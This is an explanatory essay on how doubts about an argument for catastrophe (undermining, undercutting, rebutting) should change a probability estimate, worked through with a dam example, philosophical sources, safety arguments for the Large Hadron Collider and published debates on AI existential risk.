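# Doubting an Argument for Catastrophe: What the Doubt Shows About the Risk

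## Three things a person may doubt in an argument for a catastrophe

A catastrophic argument concludes that a disaster will happen or is likely. People have made such arguments about dams, particle accelerators and, increasingly in recent years, artificial intelligence. Listeners are often not convinced, but that doesn't settle how likely the disaster is. Some doubts should lower a person's estimate of the risk a great deal and others hardly at all, and someone who says only "I'm not convinced" hasn't said which kind he has.

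The subject belongs to epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and reasonable belief. It also draws on probability theory and on argumentation theory, the study of how reasons support a conclusion and how objections defeat them.

### Some terms from probability

A person's credence in a claim is how probable they think it is, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Someone whose credence in rain tomorrow is 0.2 expects rain on about one in five such days. A person's prior is their credence before they take a given piece of evidence into account. If the person in this example has not yet looked at the forecast, 0.2 is their prior for rain.

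A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given another. Suppose it rains with probability 0.2, and a train runs late with probability 0.3 if it rains and 0.1 if it stays dry. The probability that it rains and the train is late is then 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. Two events are independent if learning about one does not change the probability of the other. A coin lands heads with probability 0.5 in any weather, so the probability of rain and heads is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Rain and late trains are not independent. The train is late with probability 0.14 over wet and dry days together, and multiplying 0.2 by 0.14 would give 0.028, less than half the right answer.

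Odds express a credence as the ratio of the probability that a claim is true to the probability that it is false, so a credence of 0.2 is odds of 1 to 4. Odds make it easy to take in evidence, because a person only has to multiply them by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. If a forecaster predicts rain before 80 percent of wet days and 20 percent of dry ones, her forecast of rain has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. It would raise odds of rain of 1 to 4 to 4 to 4, which is a credence of 0.5.

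### The dam

An engineer tells a town that the dam above it will fail. She argues that seepage has weakened the foundation, that a severe flood will come within 20 years, and that the foundation will give way in that flood. The town makes its best estimate of how likely each step is.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Seepage has weakened the foundation | 0.5 |
| Given that, a severe flood comes within 20 years | 0.4 |
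| Given both, the foundation gives way | 0.5 |

The whole route has probability 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.10. Because the flood and the collapse each have a probability conditional on what comes before, the multiplication does not assume that the steps are independent. (The flood very nearly is independent of the seepage, since the weather takes no notice of foundations. The collapse plainly depends on both.)

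The dam could also fail in some way the engineer never mentioned, such as an earthquake or a jammed gate. If at least one of her three steps does not hold, the dam still fails with probability 0.02. An overall estimate has to include both the engineer's route and this figure, each weighted by the chance that it applies.

On these numbers, the engineer overstated her case when she said that the dam will fail. But the route to failure she described still carries a one in ten chance of losing a town.

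### Premise, inference, conclusion

A resident who hears her out and is not convinced may have any of three objections in mind.

A person may doubt a premise. The engineer inferred the seepage from a damp patch at the foot of the dam, but the doubter knows that a water main runs under that spot. Attacking a premise is called undermining, and here it applies to the 0.5 for seepage.

He may accept the seepage and the flood but doubt that the dam would then collapse. Perhaps the engineer learned from old earth dams that weak foundations give way in floods, but this dam is concrete. He has no evidence that concrete dams do better; he only thinks her experience of earth dams is a poor guide. This kind of doubt is called undercutting. It challenges the step from the premises to the conclusion, and here it applies to the last 0.5.

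The resident may instead have reasons to think the conclusion itself is false, which is called rebutting the argument. For example, he may know that dams of this design and age, on this kind of ground, almost never fail, and infer that this one will probably stand. He does not need to know where the engineer went wrong. But the engineer's figures of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5 multiply to a 0.1 chance that the dam fails by one particular route, and its overall chance of failing cannot be lower than that. If the record of similar dams persuades him that the overall chance is 0.01, he must also think that at least one of the three figures is too high, even if he cannot tell which.

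The American philosopher John Pollock introduced the distinction between undercutting and rebutting in 1970, according to Prakken and Horty's *An appreciation of John Pollock's work on the computational study of argument*. Pollock was interested in reasoning that is good without being deductive. Nobody can rationally accept the premises of a valid deductive argument and deny its conclusion, but most everyday reasoning is less strict. A person who has seen many white swans and no others has a reason to think that all swans are white. If she then sees a black one in Australia, she gives up the conclusion but keeps every premise, since the swans she saw earlier really were white. Philosophers call such reasoning defeasible and the information that overturns it a defeater.

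Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning* uses the swan example to distinguish two kinds of defeater. Herbert, an ornithologist, reports that not all swans are white. His report is a rebutting defeater because it is a reason to think the generalisation false. Then Simon, whom the listener trusts, tells her that Herbert is incompetent. Simon's remark is an undercutting defeater because it gives her a reason to doubt only that Herbert's report is good evidence for what he reported. It gives her no reason to doubt that he made the report, or to think that all swans are white, since an incompetent ornithologist may be right by accident. The original argument from the white swans then regains its force, because Herbert's report was the only thing against it. Similarly, if residents near the dam dropped the engineer's argument because a consultant assured them the structure was sound, they should take it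 up again if they learn that he never visited the site.

An undercutter removes the support a piece of evidence gave to a claim, while a rebutter provides evidence against the claim. The forecast of rain raised the reader's credence from 0.2 to 0.5. If she then notices that she has picked up last month's newspaper, the forecast has a likelihood ratio of about 1, and her credence goes back to 0.2, not to zero. To get well below 0.2, she needs evidence against rain, such as a satellite picture of clear skies.

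Pollock would have objected to this translation. According to Prakken and Horty, he held that degrees of justification do not obey the laws of probability. One of his reasons was that a mathematical truth always has probability 1, so on the probabilistic view people were as justified in believing Fermat's conjecture before Andrew Wiles proved it as they were afterwards. This objection is strong in mathematics but much weaker for dams and floods, where neither outcome is a necessary truth.

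### Adding the premises

Pollock's scheme left out attacks on premises because he wanted to know what a person may infer from information she already accepts. Later work in argumentation theory added them, making three kinds of attack. *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation*, a tutorial on one of the field's main formal systems, introduces the three with an example. A speaker argues that John was in London this morning because he was in Holland Park, which is in London. Jan says that he met John in Amsterdam at about the same time, which undermines the premise that John was in the park. Now suppose the speaker believes this premise because she went jogging in the park and saw John there. The premise is then the conclusion of a smaller argument from eyesight, and Jan's testimony rebuts it. Finally, suppose John is a suspect in a robbery in the park and Jan is his friend. Witnesses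 with a reason to lie are not reliable in the ordinary way, so this undercuts the inference from Jan's testimony to John's being in Amsterdam.

Whether an objection undermines or rebuts can therefore depend on which part of the argument a person considers. The engineer's claim about seepage is a premise in her argument for the collapse and the conclusion of a smaller argument that starts from a damp patch. The resident's point about the water main undermines the larger argument by undercutting the smaller one. It shows that the patch is weak evidence of seepage, but showing that the foundation is sound would take something like a borehole into dry rock.

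The boundary between undermining and undercutting can also move. The engineer could write out her last step as the premise "if the foundation is weak and a severe flood comes, the foundation gives way". Her argument would then be deductive, with no loose inference left to undercut, and the resident's point about concrete would become an attack on the new premise. The tutorial discusses treating all undercutting this way but does not adopt the approach, partly because people do in practice jump to conclusions from premises that fall short of proof. The choice makes no difference to the arithmetic, since the last figure is 0.5 either way. It matters more in conversation, because a step that nobody has written down is easy to overlook.

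(Readers who go on to this literature should know that some authors use "undercut" for an attack on a premise. Prakken and Horty note the confusion.)

An argument for catastrophe can depend heavily on unstated premises, as a review of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* shows. The book's thesis is that an AI smarter than humans at everything would end life on Earth. The Argument's review, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, lists three premises that the book argues for at length: such an AI could destroy humanity if it wanted to, it would almost surely want something that destroys humanity as a side effect, and every existing plan to prevent this will fail. The review also identifies two premises that the book relies on but barely defends. One is that nobody can soon build such an AI without also giving it long-term goals of its own. The other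 is that waiting for further warning signs makes no sense. The reviewer more or less accepts the first explicit premise and objects mostly to the unstated ones.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, examines a similar argument and raises several types of objection. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or its long-term future.) Some undermine the argument, such as her doubt that economic pressure favours AI systems that pursue a goal by every available means. Another works more like an undercutter. She replaces "AI systems" with "corporations" in the argument, and most of the steps still look about as good as before: corporations pursue goals, nobody knows how to give them exactly the right ones, and they have far more resources than any individual. Yet hardly anyone concludes that corporations will wipe out humanity. Either the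 reasoning is unreliable or the AI version needs a further premise that distinguishes AI systems from corporations, and Grace asks those who make the argument to supply it. The comparison gives no reason to think that AI will turn out well.

### Unconvinced that it will fail, convinced that it will not

Listeners often confuse being unconvinced that a catastrophe will come with being convinced that it will not. Grace is unconvinced either way. After a long list of gaps, she concludes that the risk is a reasonable concern, and that she does not see how anyone could think disaster overwhelmingly likely. She also warns that somebody may be able to fill a gap in an argument, or may already have filled it. The reviewer in The Argument is also unconvinced either way, and was uncertain both before and after reading the book about whether developers can shape what an AI wants.

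Those two positions are far apart. Pollock describes a windowless room where Jones comes in and says that it is raining, and then Smith, who is equally reliable, comes in and says that it is not. The sensible response is to hold no belief about the weather. A person in that room is not convinced that it is raining, but it would be odd for her to leave her umbrella behind for that reason.

Believing that something is very unlikely, even with good reason, is weaker than believing that it will not happen. Pollock's example is a fair lottery with a million tickets. If one ticket-holder may conclude that her ticket will lose, every other holder may conclude the same, and together they will have concluded that no ticket wins, which is false. Each may conclude only that her ticket is highly unlikely to win. Similarly, if each of a thousand dams has a probability of 0.02 of failing in the next 20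 years, someone who says of each one "this dam will stand" has good grounds every time but will be wrong about roughly twenty of them.

Saying that the dam will probably stand is not by itself a rebuttal, because a resident who accepts all of the town's figures also believes that it will probably stand. It becomes a rebuttal when someone's reasons for it are also evidence against those figures.

### Bad arguments for true conclusions

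The argument from fallacy infers that a conclusion is false because an argument for it is bad. This is the most common way people go from being unconvinced that a catastrophe will happen to being convinced that it won't. But a bad argument can have a true conclusion. Fallacy Files' *Bad Reasons Fallacy* traces the mistake's appeal to a false symmetry. A sound argument, one with true premises and a valid inference, must have a true conclusion, so people suppose that an unsound argument must have a false one. The same site's *Fallacy Fallacy* gives the example of Fermat's last theorem, which went unproved for more than three centuries while many people offered invalid proofs. Wiles's own first attempt contained a mistake, and it would have been wrong to take that or any earlier failure as a refutation of the theorem.

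The reverse inference is also a fallacy. A person who already believes that the dam will fail may decide that the engineer's reasoning must be good because they agree with its conclusion.

Fallacy Files allows some exceptions. In a criminal trial the jury should find the defendant not guilty if every argument for the prosecution fails, and it is reasonable to reject a far-fetched claim, at least provisionally, when its supporters have nothing adequate to offer. Neither exception carries over easily to a dam. The presumption of innocence tells a court what to do when guilt is unproven, and a juror can vote to acquit while thinking it quite likely that the man did it. With the far-fetched claim, most of the work comes from its low prior. A conspiracy theory was improbable before anyone argued for it, and after the argument collapses it is improbable again. A dam with a prior of 0.02 also goes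 back to about 0.02, and whether a town can live with that is a further matter. (A long search that turns up only bad arguments can be evidence in its own right, provided a good one would probably have come to light.)

In the argument from incredulity, a person ignores the case for a catastrophe and concludes that it won't happen because they can't imagine it. Richard Dawkins attacked this reasoning in *The Blind Watchmaker* as "the argument from personal incredulity". Bebbington's *I Don't Believe It!* gives its everyday form as "That's not possible", said as though it closed the discussion. At the dam, the person might be a resident who has looked up at the same wall for sixty years and cannot picture it gone, because he has seen only the years in which it held.

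A judgement that something is improbable becomes an argument when it comes with reasons. *Probability and Incredulity* (2007), a post on the sceptics' blog NeuroLogica, makes this distinction using the example of an elaborate conspiracy. Calling the conspiracy absurd is mere ridicule, but it is an argument to work out the least that the conspirators would have had to do and how likely they were to do it all undetected. The resident can likewise offer a rebuttal by pointing to how rarely such dams fail.

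A reason for doubt can be bad even when it includes a number. NeuroLogica's example is a calculation by the astronomer Fred Hoyle, who put the chance that 2,000 proteins of 200 amino acids each would form spontaneously at 1 in 10 to the power of 40,000. Creationists cite the figure as the odds against the first cell. This is a probability argument rather than an argument from incredulity, but it gives the probability of an event that biologists do not believe took place. They think the complexity built up gradually from much simpler beginnings. A low probability for a disaster can go wrong in the same way if the person calculating it has picked a version of the disaster that nobody was predicting. But a critic can check the assumptions in a calculation and find the mistake, which is not possible when someone doubts a disaster only because they cannot imagine it.

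### What to ask a doubter

Argumentation theorists have a set of "critical questions" for testing each common pattern of argument. Prakken and Horty observe that some of these questions point to an attack on a premise, some to an undercutter and some to a rebuttal. The doubts of a person who says he is not convinced can be sorted in the same way.

- "Which claim do you doubt?" The reviewer in The Argument accepts that everyone would die if anyone built the AI that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, and bets that nobody will succeed in building it. That is doubt about whether the disaster will happen, combined with agreement about what would cause it. A resident may likewise agree that a severe flood would bring down the dam and doubt only that one is coming.
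- "If you knew that the foundation was weak and the flood was on its way, would you expect the dam to fail?" If he says yes, his doubt was about a premise, and he should say which one. If he says no, he is either undercutting or rebutting.
- "Do you have a reason to think it will stand, or only a reason to think she hasn't shown that it will fall?" This separates the two. Someone who is rebutting can name the reason, and the reason would still be there if the engineer had never spoken.
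- "What makes it improbable, apart from its being hard to picture?" He may have a perfectly good answer that he had not thought to give.
- "What probability would you put on it?" One resident says 0.4 and another says 0.001. Both of them had said that they were not convinced.

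## Turning doubt about the premises into a probability

A resident who doubts part of the engineer's argument can work out how his doubt affects the chance that the dam fails. He needs to estimate how likely her argument is to hold, how likely the dam is to fail if the argument holds, and how likely the dam is to fail if the argument doesn't hold.

Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. X can happen in only two ways, with A true or with A false. The two exclude each other, so their probabilities add. Each is the probability of two things together, worked out like that of the rain and the late train. So

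P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

where the upright bar stands for "given". Mathematicians call this the law of total probability. The term P(X|not A) is the fallback probability, meaning the chance of the catastrophe if the argument fails.

For the dam, let A be the claim that all three of the engineer's steps hold, which has probability 0.10. Her third step is that the foundation gives way, so if all three hold, the dam certainly fails and P(X|A) is 1. If any of them does not hold, the dam fails with probability 0.02. The chance of failure is

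0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.118

or 11.8 percent.

If A covers only the seepage and the flood, P(X|A) must be less than 1, because the foundation survives those two steps half the time. P(A) is then 0.2, and P(X|A) is 0.5 for a collapse of the foundation plus 0.5 × 0.02 for every other kind of failure, or 0.51. P(X) is 0.2 × 0.51 + 0.8 × 0.02, which is again 0.118.

Suppose the resident who knows about the water main lowers the probability of seepage from 0.5 to 0.2. The chance that all three steps hold falls to 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.04. The table shows the result for the dam as described and for a more dangerous dam, which has a fallback probability of 0.2 because it stands on an earthquake fault.

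| Probability of seepage | All three steps hold | Fallback probability | The dam fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 11.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 5.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.2 | 28.0% |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 23.2% |

The same doubt about the same premise halves the risk at the first dam and removes only about a sixth of it at the second. The formula gives a weighted average of P(X|A) and the fallback probability, so as the argument gets weaker the estimate slides towards the fallback probability and stops there. A resident who thinks the engineer made up the whole story should put the risk at 2 percent for the first dam and 20 percent for the second. (The choice of fallback probability therefore matters a great deal, and nothing in the formula helps with it.)

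The calculation is the same whether the resident undermines or undercuts the argument. If he accepted the engineer's figure for seepage but lowered the probability of the last step from 0.5 to 0.2 because the dam is concrete, the probability that all three steps hold would again be 0.04.

### Doubtful premises give only a minimum

The conclusion of a valid deductive argument is true whenever all the premises are true, but it may also be true when some of them are false. Multiplying out the steps therefore gives a minimum for the probability of the conclusion, though people often take the product for the probability itself. The product for the dam is 0.10, but the dam's chance of failing is 0.118, because it can fail in ways that the engineer never mentioned.

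In *Deductive Arguments and Probability*, William Lane Craig, a philosopher who defends arguments for the existence of God, answers a reader who mistook this minimum for a maximum. The reader imagined a valid argument with three independent premises, each 75 percent probable. The probability that all three are true is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.42, and the reader supposed that the conclusion could be no more probable than that. Craig replied that it could be no less probable. The question also led Craig to withdraw a standard he had long taught, that a valid argument is good if each premise is more probable than its denial. The philosopher Timothy McGrew had since convinced him that this standard is too weak, because premises that are each probably true may not all be true together.

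The figure of 0.42 depends on the premises being independent. A theorem associated with the philosopher Ernest Adams gives a minimum probability for the conclusion without that assumption. If the uncertainty of a claim is 1 minus its probability, the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion cannot exceed the sum of the uncertainties of its premises. For Craig's reader the sum is 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75, so the conclusion has a probability of at least 0.25. For an argument with two premises at 51 percent each, the guaranteed minimum is only 2 percent.

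If a valid argument for a catastrophe has five premises, each 90 percent probable, the catastrophe is at least 50 percent probable. Out of a hundred equally likely cases, each premise is false in ten. At worst, these sets of ten don't overlap, so fifty cases contain a false premise. In the other fifty, all the premises are true, so the conclusion is too. The probability that all five premises are true is 0.59 if they are independent, and 0.9 if they are all false in the same ten cases. The conclusion may also be true in cases where a premise is false, so its probability could be as high as 1. *Probabilistic Acceptance* (2013) gives the general form of the lower bound: if each of k premises has a probability above 1 − ε, their conjunction has a probability of at least 1 − kε.

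In *The Logic of Uncertainty* (1995), Edgington uses a matchbox to prove the step for two premises. Two broken matches, 0.9 and 0.8 long, lie lengthwise in a box of length 1. Their lengths add up to 1.7, so they must overlap by at least 0.7. If the lengths are the probabilities of two premises, the overlap is the probability that both are true. Repeating the step extends the result to three or more premises. Edgington credits Adams with first seeing why the result matters for valid arguments, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) traces the result itself to Patrick Suppes in 1966.

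The guarantee disappears when an argument has enough uncertain premises. Adams and Levine, in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, add a partial converse, which says that if an argument needs every one of its premises and their uncertainties add up to 1 or more, the conclusion may have a probability of 0. The uncertainties of ten premises at 90 percent add up to 1, as do those of the million premises in Pollock's lottery, each with an uncertainty of one in a million.

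Uncertainty builds up more slowly when some premises are redundant. Adams and Levine describe a telephone survey in which 629 of 1,000 people report that they are Democrats. The conclusion that exactly 629 are Democrats depends on every report being right, so with a thousand chances for error it is unsafe. The conclusion that at least 600 are Democrats can still hold if a fair number of reports are wrong. A refined version of the theorem therefore gives less weight to a premise that others can replace. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, the conclusion is that one claim is true and so is at least one of two others. The argument also includes a fourth premise that the conclusion doesn't need. The uncertainties of all the premises add up to 9/11. The refined version counts half the uncertainty of each of the two interchangeable premises and none of the unneeded one's, which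 lowers the limit on the conclusion's uncertainty to 3/11.

Two conditions are easy to miss when applying the theorem to a catastrophic argument. The first is that the argument must be valid. Edgington supposes that Mary is 90 percent likely to get a higher mark than John in a test and John is 80 percent likely to get a higher mark than Sue. Mary must then be at least 70 percent likely to get a higher mark than Sue. If the same figures are the chances of Mary beating John at tennis and John beating Sue, they put no limit on the chance that Mary beats Sue, because a player can lose to someone she would expect to beat on form. Likewise, if a resident can undercut an argument, the probabilities of its premises put no limit on the probability of its conclusion.

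The other condition is that the probabilities must be those of the premises taken separately. Two of the engineer's figures are conditional on the steps before them, which is why the town could multiply them all. Adding the uncertainties of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5 gives 1.6, which would wrongly suggest that her argument sets no minimum probability for its conclusion, when the minimum is 10 percent. Adams and Levine leave conditional premises out of their analysis, but they note that multiplying can replace adding for such premises and gives a better bound.

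### Arguments that nothing will go wrong

Doubting the engineer's argument lowered the estimated risk because she was arguing that a disaster would happen. When experts argue that a disaster is extremely unlikely, doubting their argument usually raises the estimate.

In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) ask what someone should believe after reading a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. They answer that the report gives only P(X|A), the probability of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. An argument can allow for errors in some of its parts but can't fully allow for the possibility that it is itself mistaken, so the reader has to account for that possibility separately.

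Suppose the report looks very solid, and the reader puts the chance of a serious flaw at one in a thousand. Suppose he also thinks that the catastrophe is unlikely even if there is a flaw, and puts that at one in a thousand too. The formula gives

0.999 × 1/1,000,000,000 + 1/1,000 × 1/1,000

which is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term. If the catastrophe did happen, it would be far more likely that the report contained a mistake than that the world had hit a one in a billion chance.

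Scott Alexander makes the same distinction in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, using an election as his example. A statistical model gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning, and a reader knows nothing else about the race. That figure is the confidence inside the argument. The reader's confidence outside it should be much lower, because political scientists design models badly, programmers write bugs and website staff swap the candidates' names more often than once in a billion times.

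Alexander describes an online discussion in which people used a single argument about cosmic rays to put the chance of a particle accelerator destroying the world as low as 1 in 10 to the power of 25. He replies that if a person is only 99 percent sure that the argument is sound, it can reduce their estimate by a factor of a hundred at most. Someone who started at one in a million can get down to about one in a hundred million, which is still seventeen powers of ten above the figure that assumes the argument is sound.

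This matters little when the estimate is moderate. Ord and colleagues point out that an extra term of this size might turn 10 percent into 10.001 percent, a negligible change, but could double 0.001 percent to 0.002 percent. The stakes also have to be high enough to justify a second analysis, as they are when the additional one in a million chance is of a billion deaths rather than a house fire.

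### How often arguments have flaws

The one-in-a-thousand figure was an assumption, so Ord and colleagues look for evidence about how often serious scientific arguments go wrong. They start with MEDLINE, a large database of biomedical papers, where journals had retracted about 6 papers in every 100,000. Cokol and co-workers used a statistical model to estimate that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Most retractions came from honest error. Ord and colleagues treat the retraction rate as a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws, since a paper can be badly wrong without anyone retracting it. They acknowledge that the error rate may be lower in the hard sciences than in medicine.

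To get closer to a particular argument, they divide it into its theory, its model and its calculations. A theory is general background such as Newtonian mechanics. A model applies the theory to a case, for instance by giving an asteroid a position, speed and mass and deciding whether the pull of the other planets matters. The calculations then produce a number from the model. Theory and model do not have to be perfectly true. They have to be adequate, which means accurate enough for the question, as Newtonian mechanics is for most purposes but not for the orbits of electrons. If T, M and C say that the theory is adequate, the model is adequate and the calculations are correct, then

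P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

The last factor is unconditional because a person can calculate correctly from a bad model. The model depends on the theory, so its factor is conditional on the theory.

The best evidence Ord and colleagues found on calculation errors comes from hospitals, where mistakes can kill and staff have strong reasons to be careful. Roughly 1 to 2 percent of drug administrations involved an error in the dose. Risk analysts presumably do better and have more time to check, but Ord and colleagues doubt that they do better by many orders of magnitude, and suggest a rate of one mistake per thousand simple calculations. Errors were more common in other settings. About 11 percent of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, largely from rounding and copying, and audits found errors in about 88 percent of working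 spreadsheets. A bug in a standard search routine of the programming language Java went unnoticed for nine years because it appeared only with very long lists.

Their example of a failed model is Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954. The designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the physics, but their model left out the reactions of one ingredient, lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. Their example of a failed theory is Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age. He calculated 20 to 40 million years from the planet's heat, before anyone knew that radioactive decay was heating it from within.

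These numbers support the claim that P(not A) is rarely as low as one in a billion, which is enough for the argument. They are weaker as estimates for any one safety report, because most wrong doses and rounding errors do not reverse a conclusion, and a flaw matters here only if it makes the catastrophe more likely. A broad count of errors includes many harmless mistakes, so it gives a high P(not A) and should be paired with a low fallback probability.

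### The Large Hadron Collider

Ord and colleagues tested their method on the risk that particle accelerators might destroy the Earth. The Large Hadron Collider, at CERN near Geneva, sends beams of protons around a 27-kilometre tunnel and smashes them together. Critics had suggested three ways a collision could do this. It might tip space into a lower energy state that would spread at the speed of light. It might make a clump of "strange matter" that converted ordinary atoms into more of itself. Or it might make a black hole that swallowed the planet.

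The oldest reply is that cosmic rays strike the Earth, the Moon and the stars with energies above anything in a laboratory, and these bodies still exist. But whatever a cosmic ray makes when it hits a planet at rest would move at great speed and might pass straight through, while two beams colliding head-on can make something slow enough to stay in the Earth.

Physicists faced this difficulty before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven in the United States. Dar, De Rujula and a co-worker considered strange matter made by cosmic rays colliding in open space. Such matter would slow down and end up in stars, so they used the observed rate of exploding stars to limit how often that could happen. They put the danger from the collider below 2 in a billion per year of operation. Ord and colleagues counted around thirty steps in the argument. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000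 chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere would be about 0.3 percent, more than a million times the limit that the argument gave.

Five years after that machine started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a gap in the case for its safety. The Earth's survival is poor evidence that planets are safe, because even if planets were destroyed all the time, the only people left to consider the question would be on planets that had survived. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this with a model of when planets formed, and concluded that the risk from accelerators was below one in a trillion per year.

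Most of the worry about the Large Hadron Collider was about black holes, and the reasons for not worrying kept changing, as Johnson (2017) describes in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*. In 1999 physicists said that no accelerator in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two years later two teams of theorists showed that, under certain assumptions, the collider being built at CERN could. In a 2003 report, CERN replied that any such black hole would evaporate at once by Hawking radiation, which nobody has observed. In 2004 a pioneer of the theory of black hole evaporation questioned whether it happens, and CERN commissioned new work.

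In the resulting 2008 paper, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave several arguments for safety. First, several theories imply that the black holes would evaporate rapidly. Second, if they didn't evaporate, they would probably also keep their electric charge. Those made by cosmic rays would then have stopped inside the Earth long ago, and the Earth's survival would show that they are harmless. Third, if they were both stable and neutral, either they would take longer to consume the Earth than the planet has left, or they would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can see. Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was no significant risk, but they didn't estimate its probability.

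Ord and colleagues thought this a good way to build a safety case, because each later argument is a backup in case the one before it fails. If two arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. But three arguments in one paper are unlikely to be fully independent, and the first two here both rely on current understanding of the same physics.

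Ord and colleagues then worked backwards from the level of risk that would make the experiment acceptable. The destruction of the Earth would kill at least the 6.5 billion people then alive. Suppose society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, the number of deaths multiplied by their probability. The chance of disaster, P(X), must then be below about 1.5 in 10 million. P(X|not A) × P(not A) is one of the two terms that add up to P(X), so it must also be below that figure. If only one safety argument in 10,000 as good as this one contains a serious error, P(X|not A) must be below 0.15 percent. They did not see how anyone could claim to know that without a further argument, and they concluded that the safety report should not settle the question.

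Johnson adds reasons for putting the chance of error higher than one in 10,000. All five members of the group that CERN set up to assess safety, including Mangano, worked in CERN's own theory division. John Ellis, a CERN theorist who worked on a safety report, later called the reviews a "foregone conclusion". Another reason is that one of the machine's magnet units exploded during a test in 2007. According to the director of the laboratory that built the unit, engineers had missed a simple balance of forces in the design and again in four reviews.

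All of this bears on P(not A), but it is much weaker evidence that the fallback probability was anywhere near 0.15 percent. Ord and colleagues said themselves that people had very little idea what that number should be. The 1999 assurance was wrong about whether a collider could make black holes, but that error did not make the planet's destruction likely, since such a black hole would still have to survive, stay inside the Earth and grow fast. The analysis is a convincing reason to ask for more work on the fallback probability, but less convincing evidence that the experiment was too dangerous to run. The Earth has survived since the collider started up in 2008, but that can't settle the matter either, because everyone in the dispute expected it to survive.

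### Could a flaw make the risk smaller?

One objection is that a mistake in the report could have made its estimate either too high or too low. The report may put the risk at one in a billion when the true risk is one in a trillion. Why, then, should doubt about the report raise the estimate?

Rearranging the formula gives the answer:

P(X) − P(X|A) = P(not A) × (P(X|not A) − P(X|A))

The left side is the amount by which doubt changes the estimate. It is positive if the fallback probability is above the argument's own figure and negative if it is below. When the argument's figure is one in a billion, the fallback probability can be only slightly lower. If the chance of a flaw is one in a thousand, and a flaw would mean that the catastrophe was impossible, the estimate falls by one in a trillion. Even if only half of all flaws are of that kind, and the other half leave a one in a thousand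 chance of disaster, the average fallback probability is one in two thousand. The overall risk is then about one in two million, which is five hundred times the argument's figure.

The one flaw that Tegmark and Bostrom found gives the objector some support, since correcting it gave a lower bound than the one Dar and his co-workers had given for strange matter. The flaw in the Castle Bravo calculation, however, hid a danger. The reply to the objection holds even if most flaws hide no danger, because the few that do are enough to dominate the average.

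Alexander gives a different reply, which works for probabilities that are not tiny. A reader with no information should give each candidate a 50 percent chance. The election model is the reader's only reason to put the incumbent's chances above that, so a flaw in the model should move the estimate back towards 50 percent, never higher. Alexander imagines a person who hallucinates an angel announcing that the incumbent's chances are 999,999,999 in a billion. Nobody would accept that number on the ground that it could as easily be too low as too high.

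The objection succeeds when the argument hasn't shifted anyone's probability from the prior. For example, Bob holds one ticket in a lottery with a billion players, so his chance of winning is one in a billion. The organisers may have rigged the draw, but there is no more reason to think they rigged it for Bob than for anyone else, so this possibility doesn't change his chance. Alexander adds in a footnote that a commissioner might declare everyone a winner and divide the prize a billion ways. If that counts as winning, it should raise Bob's chance, and probably accounts for most of it.

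Ord and colleagues give a similar answer to the worry that the method would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. They reply that there is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to do this, and that it seems just as likely that the world would end because someone failed to drop it, so the two risks cancel. An accelerator is different because physicists had described ways it might do harm, which gives some reason to think that running it is more dangerous than leaving it off.

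They also applied the method to their own paper. If there is a 90 percent chance that they are wrong and readers should take safety reports at face value, the estimate for the first example is 0.9 × one in a billion plus 0.1 × one in a million, or about one in ten million. Even a reader who thinks the method is probably mistaken should therefore put the risk at about a hundred times the report's figure.

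The same formula also limits how confident someone can be that a disaster will happen. Suppose an engineer's argument gives her dam a 99.9 percent chance of failing, there is a 10 percent chance that the argument is flawed, and the fallback probability is 0.02. The chance of failure is then 0.9 × 0.999 + 0.1 × 0.02, or about 90 percent. A flaw could also mean that the dam is more likely to fail than she thought, but the probability could rise by only a tenth of a percentage point above her original figure.

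## Choosing the probability that applies if the argument fails

Two people can doubt an argument equally and still disagree widely about the risk, because they fall back on different probabilities. This happened between Logan Zoellner and a reader of his post on the forum LessWrong, *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak*. Zoellner starts from a 13 percent chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI as capable as a person at most tasks) destroys humanity. He takes the figure from a prediction market, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. He ignores the arguments he thinks are bad and counts all the weak ones together as one bit of evidence, a likelihood ratio of 2. His reader agreed that the arguments for doom were incomplete or bad, but thought the arguments for survival were equally poor and started from about 50 percent.

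One bit of evidence doubles the odds. That takes Zoellner from 13 percent to 23 percent (he wrote 30 by mistake), and it would take his reader from 50 percent to 67. They could agree about every argument and still be 44 points apart. Part of that gap exists because the reader counted permanent dystopias as doom and set no time limit. For the first decade after AGI, his estimate was close to Zoellner's. Before comparing fallback probabilities, people should check that they mean the same catastrophe over the same period.

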